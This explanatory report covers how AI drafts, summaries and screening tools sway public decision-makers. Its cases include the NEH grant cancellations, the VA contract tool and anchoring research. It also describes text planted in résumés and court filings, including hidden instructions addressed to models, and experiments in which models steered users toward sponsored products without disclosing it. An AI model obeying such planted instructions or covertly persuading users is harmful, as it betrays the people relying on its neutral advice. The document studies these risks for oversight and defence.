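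The models recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). They might also recommend expensive options more often to an agency with a large budget, though nobody has tested that. Even a model that rarely recommended sponsored options could fail to disclose sponsorship. In a related test, where the user had asked for a different airline, Claude 4.5 Opus failed 98% of the time to disclose that the alternative it brought up was sponsored.

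*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of runs, but in only 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. For the OpenAI models, the same request cut the rate from 53% to zero. A purchasing officer can make this request without knowing anything about the system prompt. The request probably worked so well because the flights differed mainly in price, which is easy to compare in a table. If bids differed in quality, the model would have to judge that quality to fill in the table, and its judgments could still be slanted.

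The exact rates deserve some caution. Maier and colleagues first got a sponsored rate of 4.7%, because the model meant to classify the answers ran out of tokens before doing so.

### When real people choose

Simulated users can't show whether real people would follow the recommendation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 2,012 regular eBook readers each chose a book from a catalog of real titles. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page and the others talked to one of five leading models. Afterward, they could say whether they had noticed any steering and which books they thought the system had favored. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who had noticed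 no steering.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

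Switching from search to chat made little difference until the operator told the model to persuade. The labels and the warning then lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The labels clearly didn't cancel the persuasion, but they may have had a small effect, since the researchers had designed the trial to detect differences of about ten points and collected the labeled group's data two weeks or more after the unlabeled group's.

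Much of the persuasion seems to have come from playing down the alternatives. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. The models chose these tactics themselves, so their link with people's choices is only a correlation. Still, reviewers of bid summaries can look for similar patterns, such as a full, warm paragraph on one bidder and two lines with a reservation on each of the others.

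Disclosing that a chatbot intends to persuade may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment in the UK, found that this disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive. However, the experiment tested arguments about issues, and Salvi and colleagues' participants had also received a warning, so the two results are hard to reconcile without a test that uses products. Labels may have another effect when the buyer is an AI system. Allouah and colleagues, cited in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), found that AI shopping agents penalize items labeled "Sponsored" but favor those that the platform endorses, so a vendor trying to reach such an agent would do better to pay for the endorsement.

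Sponsored recommendations benefit the operator and the sponsor, and someone who can read the system prompt is best placed to notice them. The evidence comes from laboratories and consumer goods, and none of it documents a case in public purchasing. The participants were choosing a book worth at most $10, without the written criteria and colleagues that a purchasing officer has. It is not known whether any vendor has sold placement in a tool that a public buyer uses. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, but it labels them, shows them below the answer and says they don't affect it (Chu and Hou, 2026, *Incumbent Advantage*).

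### Known names and invented evidence

A supplier can also gain an advantage without paying anybody. Chu and Hou gave three models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from fictional ones, all with the same rating, price, number of reviews and description. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. The pattern also held for batteries and USB cables, which are easier to compare on specifications.

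The advantage disappeared quickly once the products differed. The researchers estimated that, on average, an unknown brand needed a rating only 0.075 stars higher, or a price about 7% lower, to win half the time. But the models differed widely. At the smallest rating advantage in the experiment, GPT-4o-mini chose the unknown brand 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 22%. In public purchasing, well-known suppliers might therefore benefit most when every bid meets the mandatory requirements and the summary leaves out smaller differences. This lean comes from the model itself, like those in the previous section, but it gives lesser-known bidders a reason to add something to their texts.

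Chu and Hou also tested the effect of adding claims to product descriptions. With all specifications still equal, an unknown brand won 73% of the time when its description included invented clinical evidence, the same effect as a rating 0.17 stars higher. Overt sales pressure, such as claims of limited stock, worked in only about one case in ten. The known brand's share fell to 20% when a single unknown brand used invented evidence, but recovered to 94% when all nine did, because the claims no longer distinguished any of them. Brands that made no such claims while others did received no recommendations, so an honest bidder could lose without learning why.

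An official could catch an invented trial by searching for it, but only if the summary mentions the trial as well as the recommendation.

### Text planted in applications

*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on résumés, product listings and research papers. In the recruitment test, the best candidate met all three criteria (education, experience and skills) and the others met two. The researchers added text to one of the weaker applications without changing the person's qualifications. A made-up endorsement from a senior figure cut the share of correct choices from 83.5% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 82% to 73.5% for GPT-4o. Claims that the weaker candidate had a competing offer did not lower accuracy. In product listings, false claims of popularity lowered accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 points in all four leading models.

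Planted instructions addressed to the model lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in recruitment by 39 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 27. That rise is hard to believe, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy before any text was planted also ranged from 56.5% to 91% between tests, so the individual figures are shaky.

How close the decision was mattered here too. When the weaker candidates met only one criterion, GPT-4o chose correctly in at least 98% of cases, whatever the researchers planted. The danger is therefore greatest among near-equal finalists, where a planted line helps the weaker applicant and the better one cannot find out. A warning in the system prompt eliminated GPT-4o's loss from planted instructions in recruitment, but only reduced its loss from popularity claims in product listings from 19.5 points to 8.5.

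These were laboratory tests, but applicants do try this, often hiding the text from human readers. Estimates of how often they do it vary widely. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports hidden instructions in at least 1% of 200,000 résumés on a hiring platform. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI (The Star, 2025). In a Greenhouse survey, 41% of US job seekers admitted using it (Fortune, 2025).

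The survey counts people who have ever hidden instructions in a résumé, while the other two figures count documents. ManpowerGroup's count may also include invisible keywords, an older trick that involves no instruction to a model. CPA Practice Advisor's *Survey* reports that Greenhouse surveyed 1,200 US job seekers, and that 22% of the hiring managers it also surveyed had caught hidden text in a résumé. The 1% is probably the best guide to a typical pile of résumés, and it is a minimum. None of the figures shows how many applicants got an interview this way.

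### Courts and tenders

Public bodies have also received documents containing hidden text. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for putting white text on a white background in a petition, telling the court's AI tools not to challenge it. The court itself found the text. A Connecticut court sanctioned a plaintiff for hidden instructions in his filings, although the court doesn't use AI to review documents, according to the OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026). In both cases the text was meant to help the party that filed it against an opponent, who could have found it by searching the file.

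Nobody appears to have documented planted text in a public tender. The closest case on record involves accidental errors in a bid for a Polish road contract. According to Global Construction Review, the company Exdrog submitted a bid containing material that an AI system had made up. The chamber that heard the case ruled the material an oversight rather than fraud, but still disqualified the bid. Exdrog's president denied knowingly using AI.

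## What summaries and yes-or-no screening leave out

A summary can mislead an official even when the request is neutral and nobody has planted anything in the file. Suppose a consultant's 60-page report concludes that the bus depot will cost $4 million to maintain over ten years, provided the city repairs the drainage first. An analyst asks a model for a half-page summary, which includes the $4 million but leaves out the drainage. Every sentence in the summary may be correct, but the director who reads it will underestimate the cost of the depot and has no particular reason to open the full report.

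To shorten a file, a model has to drop some passages. Conditions like the drainage are easy to drop because the sentence reads just as well without them. The model also orders the remaining points, which matters if the director has time only for the first few. The most drastic way to shorten a file is to replace it with a category, such as yes or no.

The wording of a yes-or-no question sets the cutoff for a category. If a city asks which of its projects "relate at all to" climate, both a sea wall and a depot with one solar panel qualify, but only the sea wall does if the city asks which projects "mainly concern" climate. Someone who sees only the list of qualifying projects can't tell which question was asked.

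Screening also produces errors that reviewers may not be able to see. Suppose an office has 1,000 contracts and could do without 50 of them. A model flags 45 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 that the office needs. It classifies 90% of the contracts correctly, but about two thirds of the 140 it flags are mistakes. Reviewers who read the 140 can remove the 95, but they won't find the five dispensable contracts that the model missed. When a model shortlists job applicants, such misses do more harm than false alarms.

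### How often a summary changes the tone

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured two of these changes. On average across the models they tested, summaries had a different sentiment from their source in 26.42% of cases and favored the early part of the source in 10.12%.

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the same paper, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted any difference between the two labels as a change of framing. To measure emphasis, they divided each source into thirds and computed how similar the summary was to each third. They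 counted a summary as favoring the beginning if it matched the first third more closely than the middle third by a set margin.

In the earlier version, no more than about 4% of any model's summaries reversed completely, from positive to negative or the other way. In product reviews the most common shift was from positive to neutral, and in interviews it was between neutral and negative, in both directions.

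It can be hard to tell whether such a shift is a fault. In one of the paper's examples, a customer praised a tablet's apps, price and weight, complained about its storage, and ended the review by deciding to return it. GPT-3.5's summary condensed the praise into half a sentence and devoted the rest to the complaints. The classifier labeled the review neutral and the summary negative, so this counted as a change. A shopper might well find the summary fair, given the customer's decision to return the tablet. The 26% is therefore not the share of summaries that would mislead someone, and part of it may be due to classifier mistakes.

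The rate also depends on the model. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini changed the framing of 34.5% of the reviews, while the other three models in the earlier version each changed between 14.5% and 16%. All four are small or old by current standards, and newer models may do better.

Alessa and colleagues also found that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The measured shifts don't easily explain this, since turning positive reviews into neutral ones should make people less keen to buy. The result may depend on which summaries they saw. The researchers acknowledged that the test involved low stakes, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, but Alessa suggested that the effect could matter more for summaries of medical documents or of students' profiles in school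 admissions. A summary of an employee's file seems similar to a summary of a student's profile.

Asking the model to be careful did not reliably help. In the earlier version, Alessa and colleagues told Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to be an unbiased summarizer that leaves out no part of the text and does not change its sentiment. Its summaries of reviews matched their sources more closely overall, but the share with changed framing went from 14.5% to 15.2%, and the share that favored the beginning of the review rose from 7% to 22.9%. An office that adds "summarize neutrally" to its template should probably check whether the instruction has any effect.

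### A sorting tool with a check built in

The British government uses a tool called Consult to sort the public's responses to policy proposals by theme. The government says the tool sorted about 50,000 responses in roughly two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The check took more than nine tenths of the recorded time, so it was far more than a cursory approval.

Even so, 22 hours is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read everything. At 80 seconds each, they could have read a random sample of about 1,000 responses, or 2%. A sample of that size gives a good estimate of how often the tool puts a response under the wrong theme, but it is much less useful for finding rare points. If 25 people had raised the same objection, there would be about a 60% chance (0.98^25) that the sample included none of them.

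A point that only 25 people raise in a consultation can still matter, because those people might be the engineers who know that the site floods. Experts can look for such points by, for example, reading the responses that the tool could not place under any theme. People who sort 50,000 responses by hand will also miss things, so the tool should be compared with tired staff. Figures for time alone can't show which method misses more.

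### One question about 1,162 grants

In the next case, officials barely checked ChatGPT's answers. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds books, archives, museums and documentaries, normally after outside experts, staff and an advisory council have reviewed each application. In early April 2025 the government canceled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million, using ChatGPT to help choose them. Grant holders and scholarly associations sued, and Judge Colleen McMahon drew on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the case in her ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

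The review of grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) began without AI. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion, or DEI. NEH staff went through the awards made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On March 12, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the cost-cutting office DOGE first met with the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal," "gay" and "melting pot," and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants."

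Fox then turned to the grants that the staff had rated as not applicable. He submitted 1,162 descriptions to ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt asked for a yes or no and an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he didn't know how the model understood it. Each answer condensed an already short description of the project, and neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

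Many humanities projects deal with some group of people, so the words "at all" set a very low cutoff. ChatGPT answered yes for a study of ancient writings attributed to Moses, with a reference to Jewish thought, and for a book about American women in Paris. It also answered yes for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, which the first Trump administration had condemned.

In the strangest case, ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes. Its explanation restated the description and added the tag "#DEI" without naming any connection. Anyone who compared the answer with the prompt could have noticed that it also broke two of Fox's rules by running well past 120 characters and using the forbidden phrase "this description."

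Fox merged the answers with the staff's ratings, according to *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief by the American Council of Learned Societies and its fellow plaintiffs. The merged spreadsheet contained 1,057 grants, each with a "Yes" in the DEI column. It included every grant the staff had rated high and some they had rated medium or low, so the staff's gradations disappeared too. A second column gave the reason, which was either ChatGPT's sentence or a statement that NEH had identified DEI involvement.

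ChatGPT said yes to around two thirds of the 1,162 descriptions, by a rough estimate. According to the brief, roughly 400 grants had been flagged by neither the staff nor ChatGPT. If all of these were among the 1,162, ChatGPT said yes to about 760. Dividing 1,057 by 1,162 gives a higher figure, 91%, because the list of 1,057 also contains the grants that the staff had flagged. The 97% that appears in some reports is the share of all active grants that the government canceled.

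Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, saw the list but did not know who had written the reasons or that ChatGPT was involved. On April 1 he told Fox in writing that "we think these projects are harmless when it comes to promoting DEI," referring to the grants his staff had rated as not applicable. He recommended keeping the ones whose stated reason showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. They also canceled most of the 400 or so grants that nobody had flagged, and kept only about 40 grants from the Biden years. Fox sent the notices himself, with McDonald's name in the signature line.

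McDonald was formally the deciding official, but in practice he could only make recommendations about a list whose origin he didn't know, and DOGE could ignore them.

### Who made the classification

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the mass cancellation was unlawful because it discriminated against viewpoints protected by the First Amendment, it violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. She barred the government from enforcing the cancellations.

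The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint, and that Fox had used the tool only to bring out context in the descriptions. In a passage that SDNY Blog reproduces, McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's old excuse that the devil was to blame. "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT," she wrote. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and chosen the criterion, and she found no meaningful review of whether the answers made sense.

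This settles who was responsible but not how much the model contributed. DOGE didn't define "DEI," so ChatGPT had to interpret the term 1,162 times. A different model, or the same one given a definition, would presumably have classified some cases differently, and the government would have been just as responsible for the result.

The prompt also became evidence. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* argues that the exchange with ChatGPT revealed the officials' motive with a directness extremely rare in constitutional cases. In one answer, the model's stated reason was that the grant explored a Black-led project. Officials who screen a thousand files by hand seldom write down such a reason for each one.

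The government appealed on July 6, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The case was still open in late August, so a higher court may still change the ruling.

### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

DOGE had used a similar screen at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals. An executive order in February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA has about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, joined DOGE's effort there on March 17 and finished a first version of the screening tool the next day. The tool labeled contracts "munchable" if the department could supposedly do without them. ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts and reported on them in June 2025.

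The tool gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. The model processed this excerpt twice, first to extract details such as the contract's value and then to decide whether the contract was munchable. According to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts, the decision depended mostly on whether the contract directly supported patient care and whether VA staff could do the work themselves, both of which were loosely defined.

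An internet connection is munchable under the first test, and the model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices. It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. It had labeled every field for that contract "not found" and cited a lack of evidence of direct clinical support. Missing information thus counted against a contract, even though the tool had cut off most of the text.

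The model also reported that about 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were available in public databases, so a model wasn't needed to extract them. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected these errors.

The instructions had changed over time toward flagging more contracts. Lavingia thought that one section was probably added because a DOGE colleague had found an earlier version not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that every clarification prompted by past errors addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Nobody seems to have made the same effort for contracts it had flagged wrongly. The model was also instructed to cancel DEI contracts, again without a definition, but it flagged very few, perhaps because the first pages of a contract seldom contain anything relevant.

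The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia told ProPublica that he gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top and the others below. People working through a long list under a deadline are likely to spend most of their time at the top.

Lavingia acknowledged mistakes, which he blamed partly on a lack of time and proper tools. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he said, and he stressed that no contract ended without human review. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, praised the review as a "commonsense precedent." He said VA contracting experts and senior staff review each decision several times, and the department makes contingency plans before it cancels services for veterans that it can't provide itself.

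It's unclear how thorough those reviews were. VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each defense to 255 characters. The tool didn't cause that limit, but if it stayed in force, employees had about two sentences to correct a model's mistake about a ceiling lift.

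### Whether the models changed the outcome

In both cases, the officials already knew what they wanted, so the cases are weaker evidence of AI influence than they appear. If the officials would have canceled the same grants without the model, it supplied reasons and saved time but had almost no influence on which grants they canceled.

Cavanaugh testified that no NEH grant related to DEI could be on the list of grants to keep, so a yes from ChatGPT meant a grant would be cut. A no gave little protection, since only about 40 of the 400 or so unflagged grants survived. If ChatGPT had said no to the roughly 760 grants it flagged, and they had survived at the same rate, a rough calculation suggests that about 75 more would have been kept. That would have mattered to the scholars or museums involved, but it is a small share of the more than 1,400 cancellations.

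Even this estimate could be too high, because the grants that were kept tended to be on subjects the administration liked, such as the papers of George Washington. It could also be too low. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that the review began with DEI and only later extended to anything that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. A spreadsheet with more than a thousand ready-made reasons may have made it easier to extend the review. But McDonald testified that the aim was a "clean slate," and Fox had started his list of "Craziest Grants" before he met the agency's leaders.

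McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and then supplied them. Models adapt to what users seem to want, as the pricing experiment with the $160 shirt showed. But if the estimate above is right, ChatGPT answered no about a third of the time, which is a lot if it was only giving the men what they seemed to want. The phrase "relate at all" could by itself explain most of the odd answers.

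The VA's tool had more opportunity to affect which contracts ended, even if DOGE had already decided to make cuts. The NEH's portfolio was small enough for two people to cancel nearly all of it. Nobody could cancel all of the VA's 76,000 contracts, or read them all in 30 days, so someone or something had to choose. A contract the model didn't flag may have escaped attention altogether.

But the evidence that this happened is thin. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had canceled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research. The department said it had ended nearly 600 contracts in total. Some of the two dozen might have been canceled without the tool, since DOGE was already selecting VA contracts before Lavingia wrote it. Measuring the tool's influence would require comparing cancellation rates for flagged contracts and similar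 unflagged ones. The false values could provide another test. If contracts with an invented $34 million value were canceled more often than comparable contracts with the right figure, the model's number must have affected cancellations. Both comparisons require a full list of canceled contracts, which the VA had not given Congress when ProPublica published its report.

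## How anchors, defaults and wording move the person who reviews a draft

At the NEH, Fox and Cavanaugh knew what they wanted before they asked ChatGPT. Most people who review a draft have less fixed opinions. A finance director may think maintaining the bus depot should cost between $3 million and $6 million, and would approve any figure in that range that came with a sensible explanation. Decades before language models existed, psychologists were studying how much the first figure such a person sees influences their judgment.

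### Starting from someone else's number

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic anchoring experiment. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of UN members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

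People also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median answer was 2,250 for students who saw the numbers in descending order (8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) and 512 for those who saw them in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, but not nearly far enough.

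Tversky and Kahneman argue that anchors work because people start from the figure at hand, adjust it, and stop too early. Suppose a director would accept any share for education between 26% and 32% of a fund. She may raise a draft figure of 24% to 26%, or lower one of 40% to 32%, and stop there because the share now seems acceptable. Another explanation is that a number brings to mind facts that fit it. An AI draft can supply such facts, because it usually includes a justification for its figure, so the figure may well influence a reviewer more than a number spun on a wheel of fortune.

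Anchoring affects public employees too. In a survey experiment with 1,221 public managers and employees in the UK, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020, *Designing to Debias*) replicated an earlier finding that last year's performance rating influences the new one regardless of the employee's actual performance. Cantarelli, Belle and Belardinelli (2020, *Behavioral Public HR*) found that anchoring severely biased how the nursing staff of a local health authority assessed their subordinates. A model that drafts appraisals from last year's files could introduce this kind of anchor into every appraisal.

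An anchor can change someone's estimate without changing what they do. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found large anchoring effects on doctors' numerical judgments, and making the doctors accountable did not reduce them. Yet the doctors chose the same treatments whether the anchor was low or high. A contract award resembles the treatment choice, since a shifted estimate matters only if it changes which bidder comes first. Anchoring can affect a budget more directly, because the number is what the reviewer is deciding.

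### Leaving the draft as it is

In many offices, a drafted figure goes forward unless somebody changes it, which makes it a default as well as an anchor. Changing it takes effort, and a reviewer may assume that whoever prepared it had good reasons. An official who raises education's share of the budget from 24% to 30% has to take six points from another department and defend the change to its head, but may never have to explain leaving the figure at 24%.

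An analyst who writes a justification from scratch has to decide what belongs in it. Someone who edits an existing draft mostly checks whether each sentence is right, and can easily miss that nobody mentioned the drainage. Offices use these tools to save effort, so reviewers are probably most tempted to leave a draft alone where the tool saves the most work. Kingsland's anti-discrimination policy, which passed with only the contact details changed, is an extreme case.

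### The same facts in different words

*Prospect Theory Goes Public* (Belle, Cantarelli and Belardinelli, 2018) reports five experiments in which the framing of outcomes influenced decisions in several areas of public policy and management. The risk varies with the kind of document. Belardinelli, Bellé and colleagues ran survey experiments with Italian municipal executives, who were more susceptible to framing when they judged past performance than when they used the same kind of information to plan. In his thesis, Belardinelli (2020) gives service evaluation as an example of judging past performance and resource allocation as an example of planning.

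An AI summary of how the library performed last year may therefore need more careful review than the wording of the library's budget request for next year. The evaluation and the request are not fully separate, because a poor evaluation can become the reason for a smaller budget.

Asking the executives to justify their evaluations did not remove the effect. An official using an AI tool might not even write the justification. However, Cantarelli and colleagues eliminated a framing effect among the nursing staff with a debiasing intervention, so such effects aren't inevitable.

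### Two measures of the pull

To measure anchoring, researchers give one group a high anchor and another group a low one, then compare the groups' median estimates:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) introduced this approach in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They first asked a separate group for estimates without an anchor, then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers. This keeps the anchors within the range people might guess and makes different questions comparable.

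Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, reports that the anchoring index in people is typically 0.3 to 0.6. Vaccaro also measured the index in language models, under 2,430 combinations of model, wording and other settings, and found values from below zero to above one. An index measured in one setup is therefore a poor guide to other setups, at least for models.

The other measure needs each person's opinion before and after the advice:

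weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Weight of advice measures how far people move toward advice they receive, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average of 0.39. The average was 0.48 when the description of the advisor suggested good advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice. This description was the only factor with an independent effect, though the comparison left out the actual accuracy of the advice, which could be established for only 35% of the results. Reviewers might therefore give more weight to a well-written AI draft because it looks like expert work, whether or not its figures are any good.

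The true average is probably somewhat lower than 0.39. Researchers usually count a move away from the advice as zero, which pushes the average up, and Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low values were less likely to be published.

### A $50 million fund

Suppose an official would give education 30% of a $50 million fund, which is $15 million. The official then reads an AI draft that gives education 24%, or $12 million. With a weight of advice of 0.4, the decision is

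30% + 0.4 × (24% − 30%) = 27.6%

Education gets $13.8 million, which is $1.2 million less than the official would have given it without the draft.

Calculating the weight of advice requires the official's initial figure, but officials often open the draft first and may never form one. The anchoring index still works, because it compares groups who read different drafts. In a simple case the two measures are equal. If every official moves a share *w* of the way from an initial figure to the draft, the final figure is (1 − *w*) × initial + *w* × draft. Two groups with the same initial figures then differ by *w* times the gap between their drafts, so the index equals *w*. With *w* = 0.4, drafts of 24% and 34% would lead to decisions four percentage points apart, a difference of $2 million.

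Real officials won't all have the same *w*. An average of 0.4 could also mean that four in ten officials adopt the draft and six ignore it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem and cites earlier research in which responses clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1. In the paper's own experiment, 89 people estimated the mix of blue and orange pixels on a screen with a machine's help, and averaging was the most common strategy.

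A draft's effect on a committee's decision can depend on whether every member moves partway toward it or only some members adopt it. If ten members would each give education 30% of the budget, the draft gives it 24%, and all ten move 40% of the way to the draft, the committee settles on 27.6%. If four adopt the draft and six ignore it, a majority still wants 30%, and education may lose nothing.

The weight also depends on how far the advice is from the person's own view, but studies disagree about how. Love and colleagues cite one experiment in which people gave less weight to distant advice, another in which they gave it more, and a third that found no difference. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) found a curved relationship between distance and weight in six experiments. A weight of 0.4 is a reasonable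 assumption for a draft six points away, but applying it to a draft that gave education 5% would be risky.

### When following a draft is reasonable

An official who moves toward a draft may simply be learning from it. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, makes this objection to a 2022 paper by Rastogi and colleagues. In their first experiment, online workers used a model to help predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told them that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice cases to match. They then reversed some of its predictions in the real test, where its accuracy was 58%. Workers who followed the model made mistakes, but Collins argues that following it was reasonable, given what the researchers had told them.

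In a second experiment, workers who used a model did better than unaided workers when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. Overall, using the model made little difference, because it was about as good as the unaided workers.

Collins thinks people more often err in the other direction. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. In data from another experiment, he found that one group of participants who could change some of a model's forecasts made them less accurate. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* mentions anchoring as a possible cause of this error too, because people who have already made an estimate stay too close to it.

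A little algebra shows what the dispute depends on. Assume that a correct figure exists, that the official's errors and the draft's errors are independent, and that their typical sizes are *s* and *d*. Let the draft also have a slant of size *b*. If the official gives the draft a weight *w*, the expected squared error of the decision is (1 − *w*)²*s*² + *w*²(*d*² + *b*²). The best weight is the one that makes this as small as possible:

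best *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *d*² + *b*²)

If the draft has no slant and the errors are of equal size, the best weight is 0.5, which is also the benchmark for rational advice-taking that Bailey and colleagues use. By that standard, the official in the example should have moved further toward the draft. But if both typical errors are four percentage points and the draft has a slant of six points against education, the best weight falls to 16/68, or about 0.24, and the official's 0.4 is too high. The weight alone is not enough to judge whether the official relied on the draft too much, because that depends on the slant.

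Movement toward a figure that contains no information is better evidence of bias. Collins's objection doesn't apply to the wheel of fortune, because a number from a wheel contains no information about the United Nations. In some other experiments, participants moved toward advice that researchers had introduced as useless. The weight of 0.32 given to advisors who seemed poor is weaker evidence, because by the same formula that weight would be right for an unbiased advisor whose errors were about one and a half times as large as the person's own.

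An office could separate the two explanations by telling officials who had seen the 24% that it was left over from another city's template, then comparing their decisions with those of officials who never saw it. Any remaining difference would be hard to explain as learning.

Collins's argument works best for estimates such as the depot's maintenance cost, where there will eventually be a right answer. Education's share of a fund is partly a choice between priorities, and averaging two opinions doesn't bring it closer to a correct value. The official might still have good reason to move toward the draft's figure, for example if the draft mentions a fall in enrollment the official had overlooked. But people seem to give advice more weight when there is no clear answer. When the advisor's description was neutral, Bailey and colleagues found an average weight of 0.55 for subjective or uncertain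 estimates and 0.35 for objective ones. The first category also includes things like stock forecasts, so the 0.55 doesn't cleanly measure how people treat questions of priority.

Even a reasonable official passes on part of a draft's slant. If a slant lowered education's drafted share from 26% to 24%, and the official gave the draft a weight of 0.4, education would lose 0.8 points, or $400,000, whether the official gave it that weight out of habit or after careful thought.

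### Suggested dates and assigned cases in Peru

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories and surveys, but Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran an experiment inside Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts prepare cases against companies and propose fines. The experiment covered 95 analysts and 1,405 cases in the second half of 2023. The agency used an optimization program, not a language model, to assign cases and calculate a suggested completion date for each.

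The researchers randomly assigned 39 analysts to cases chosen by managers and 56 to cases chosen by the program. Separately, they randomized which cases displayed a suggested date, except for 34 analysts in the program's group who saw dates on all their cases. Analysts faced no consequences for ignoring a date, so the dates were weaker than a default in the strict sense.

Analysts finished about 40% of all cases by the end of the year. A suggested date raised this share by about 4 percentage points. Assignment by the program, which the agency had expected to help, lowered it by about 5. Both estimates are uncertain because they are statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and only after adjusting for differences between analysts and cases.

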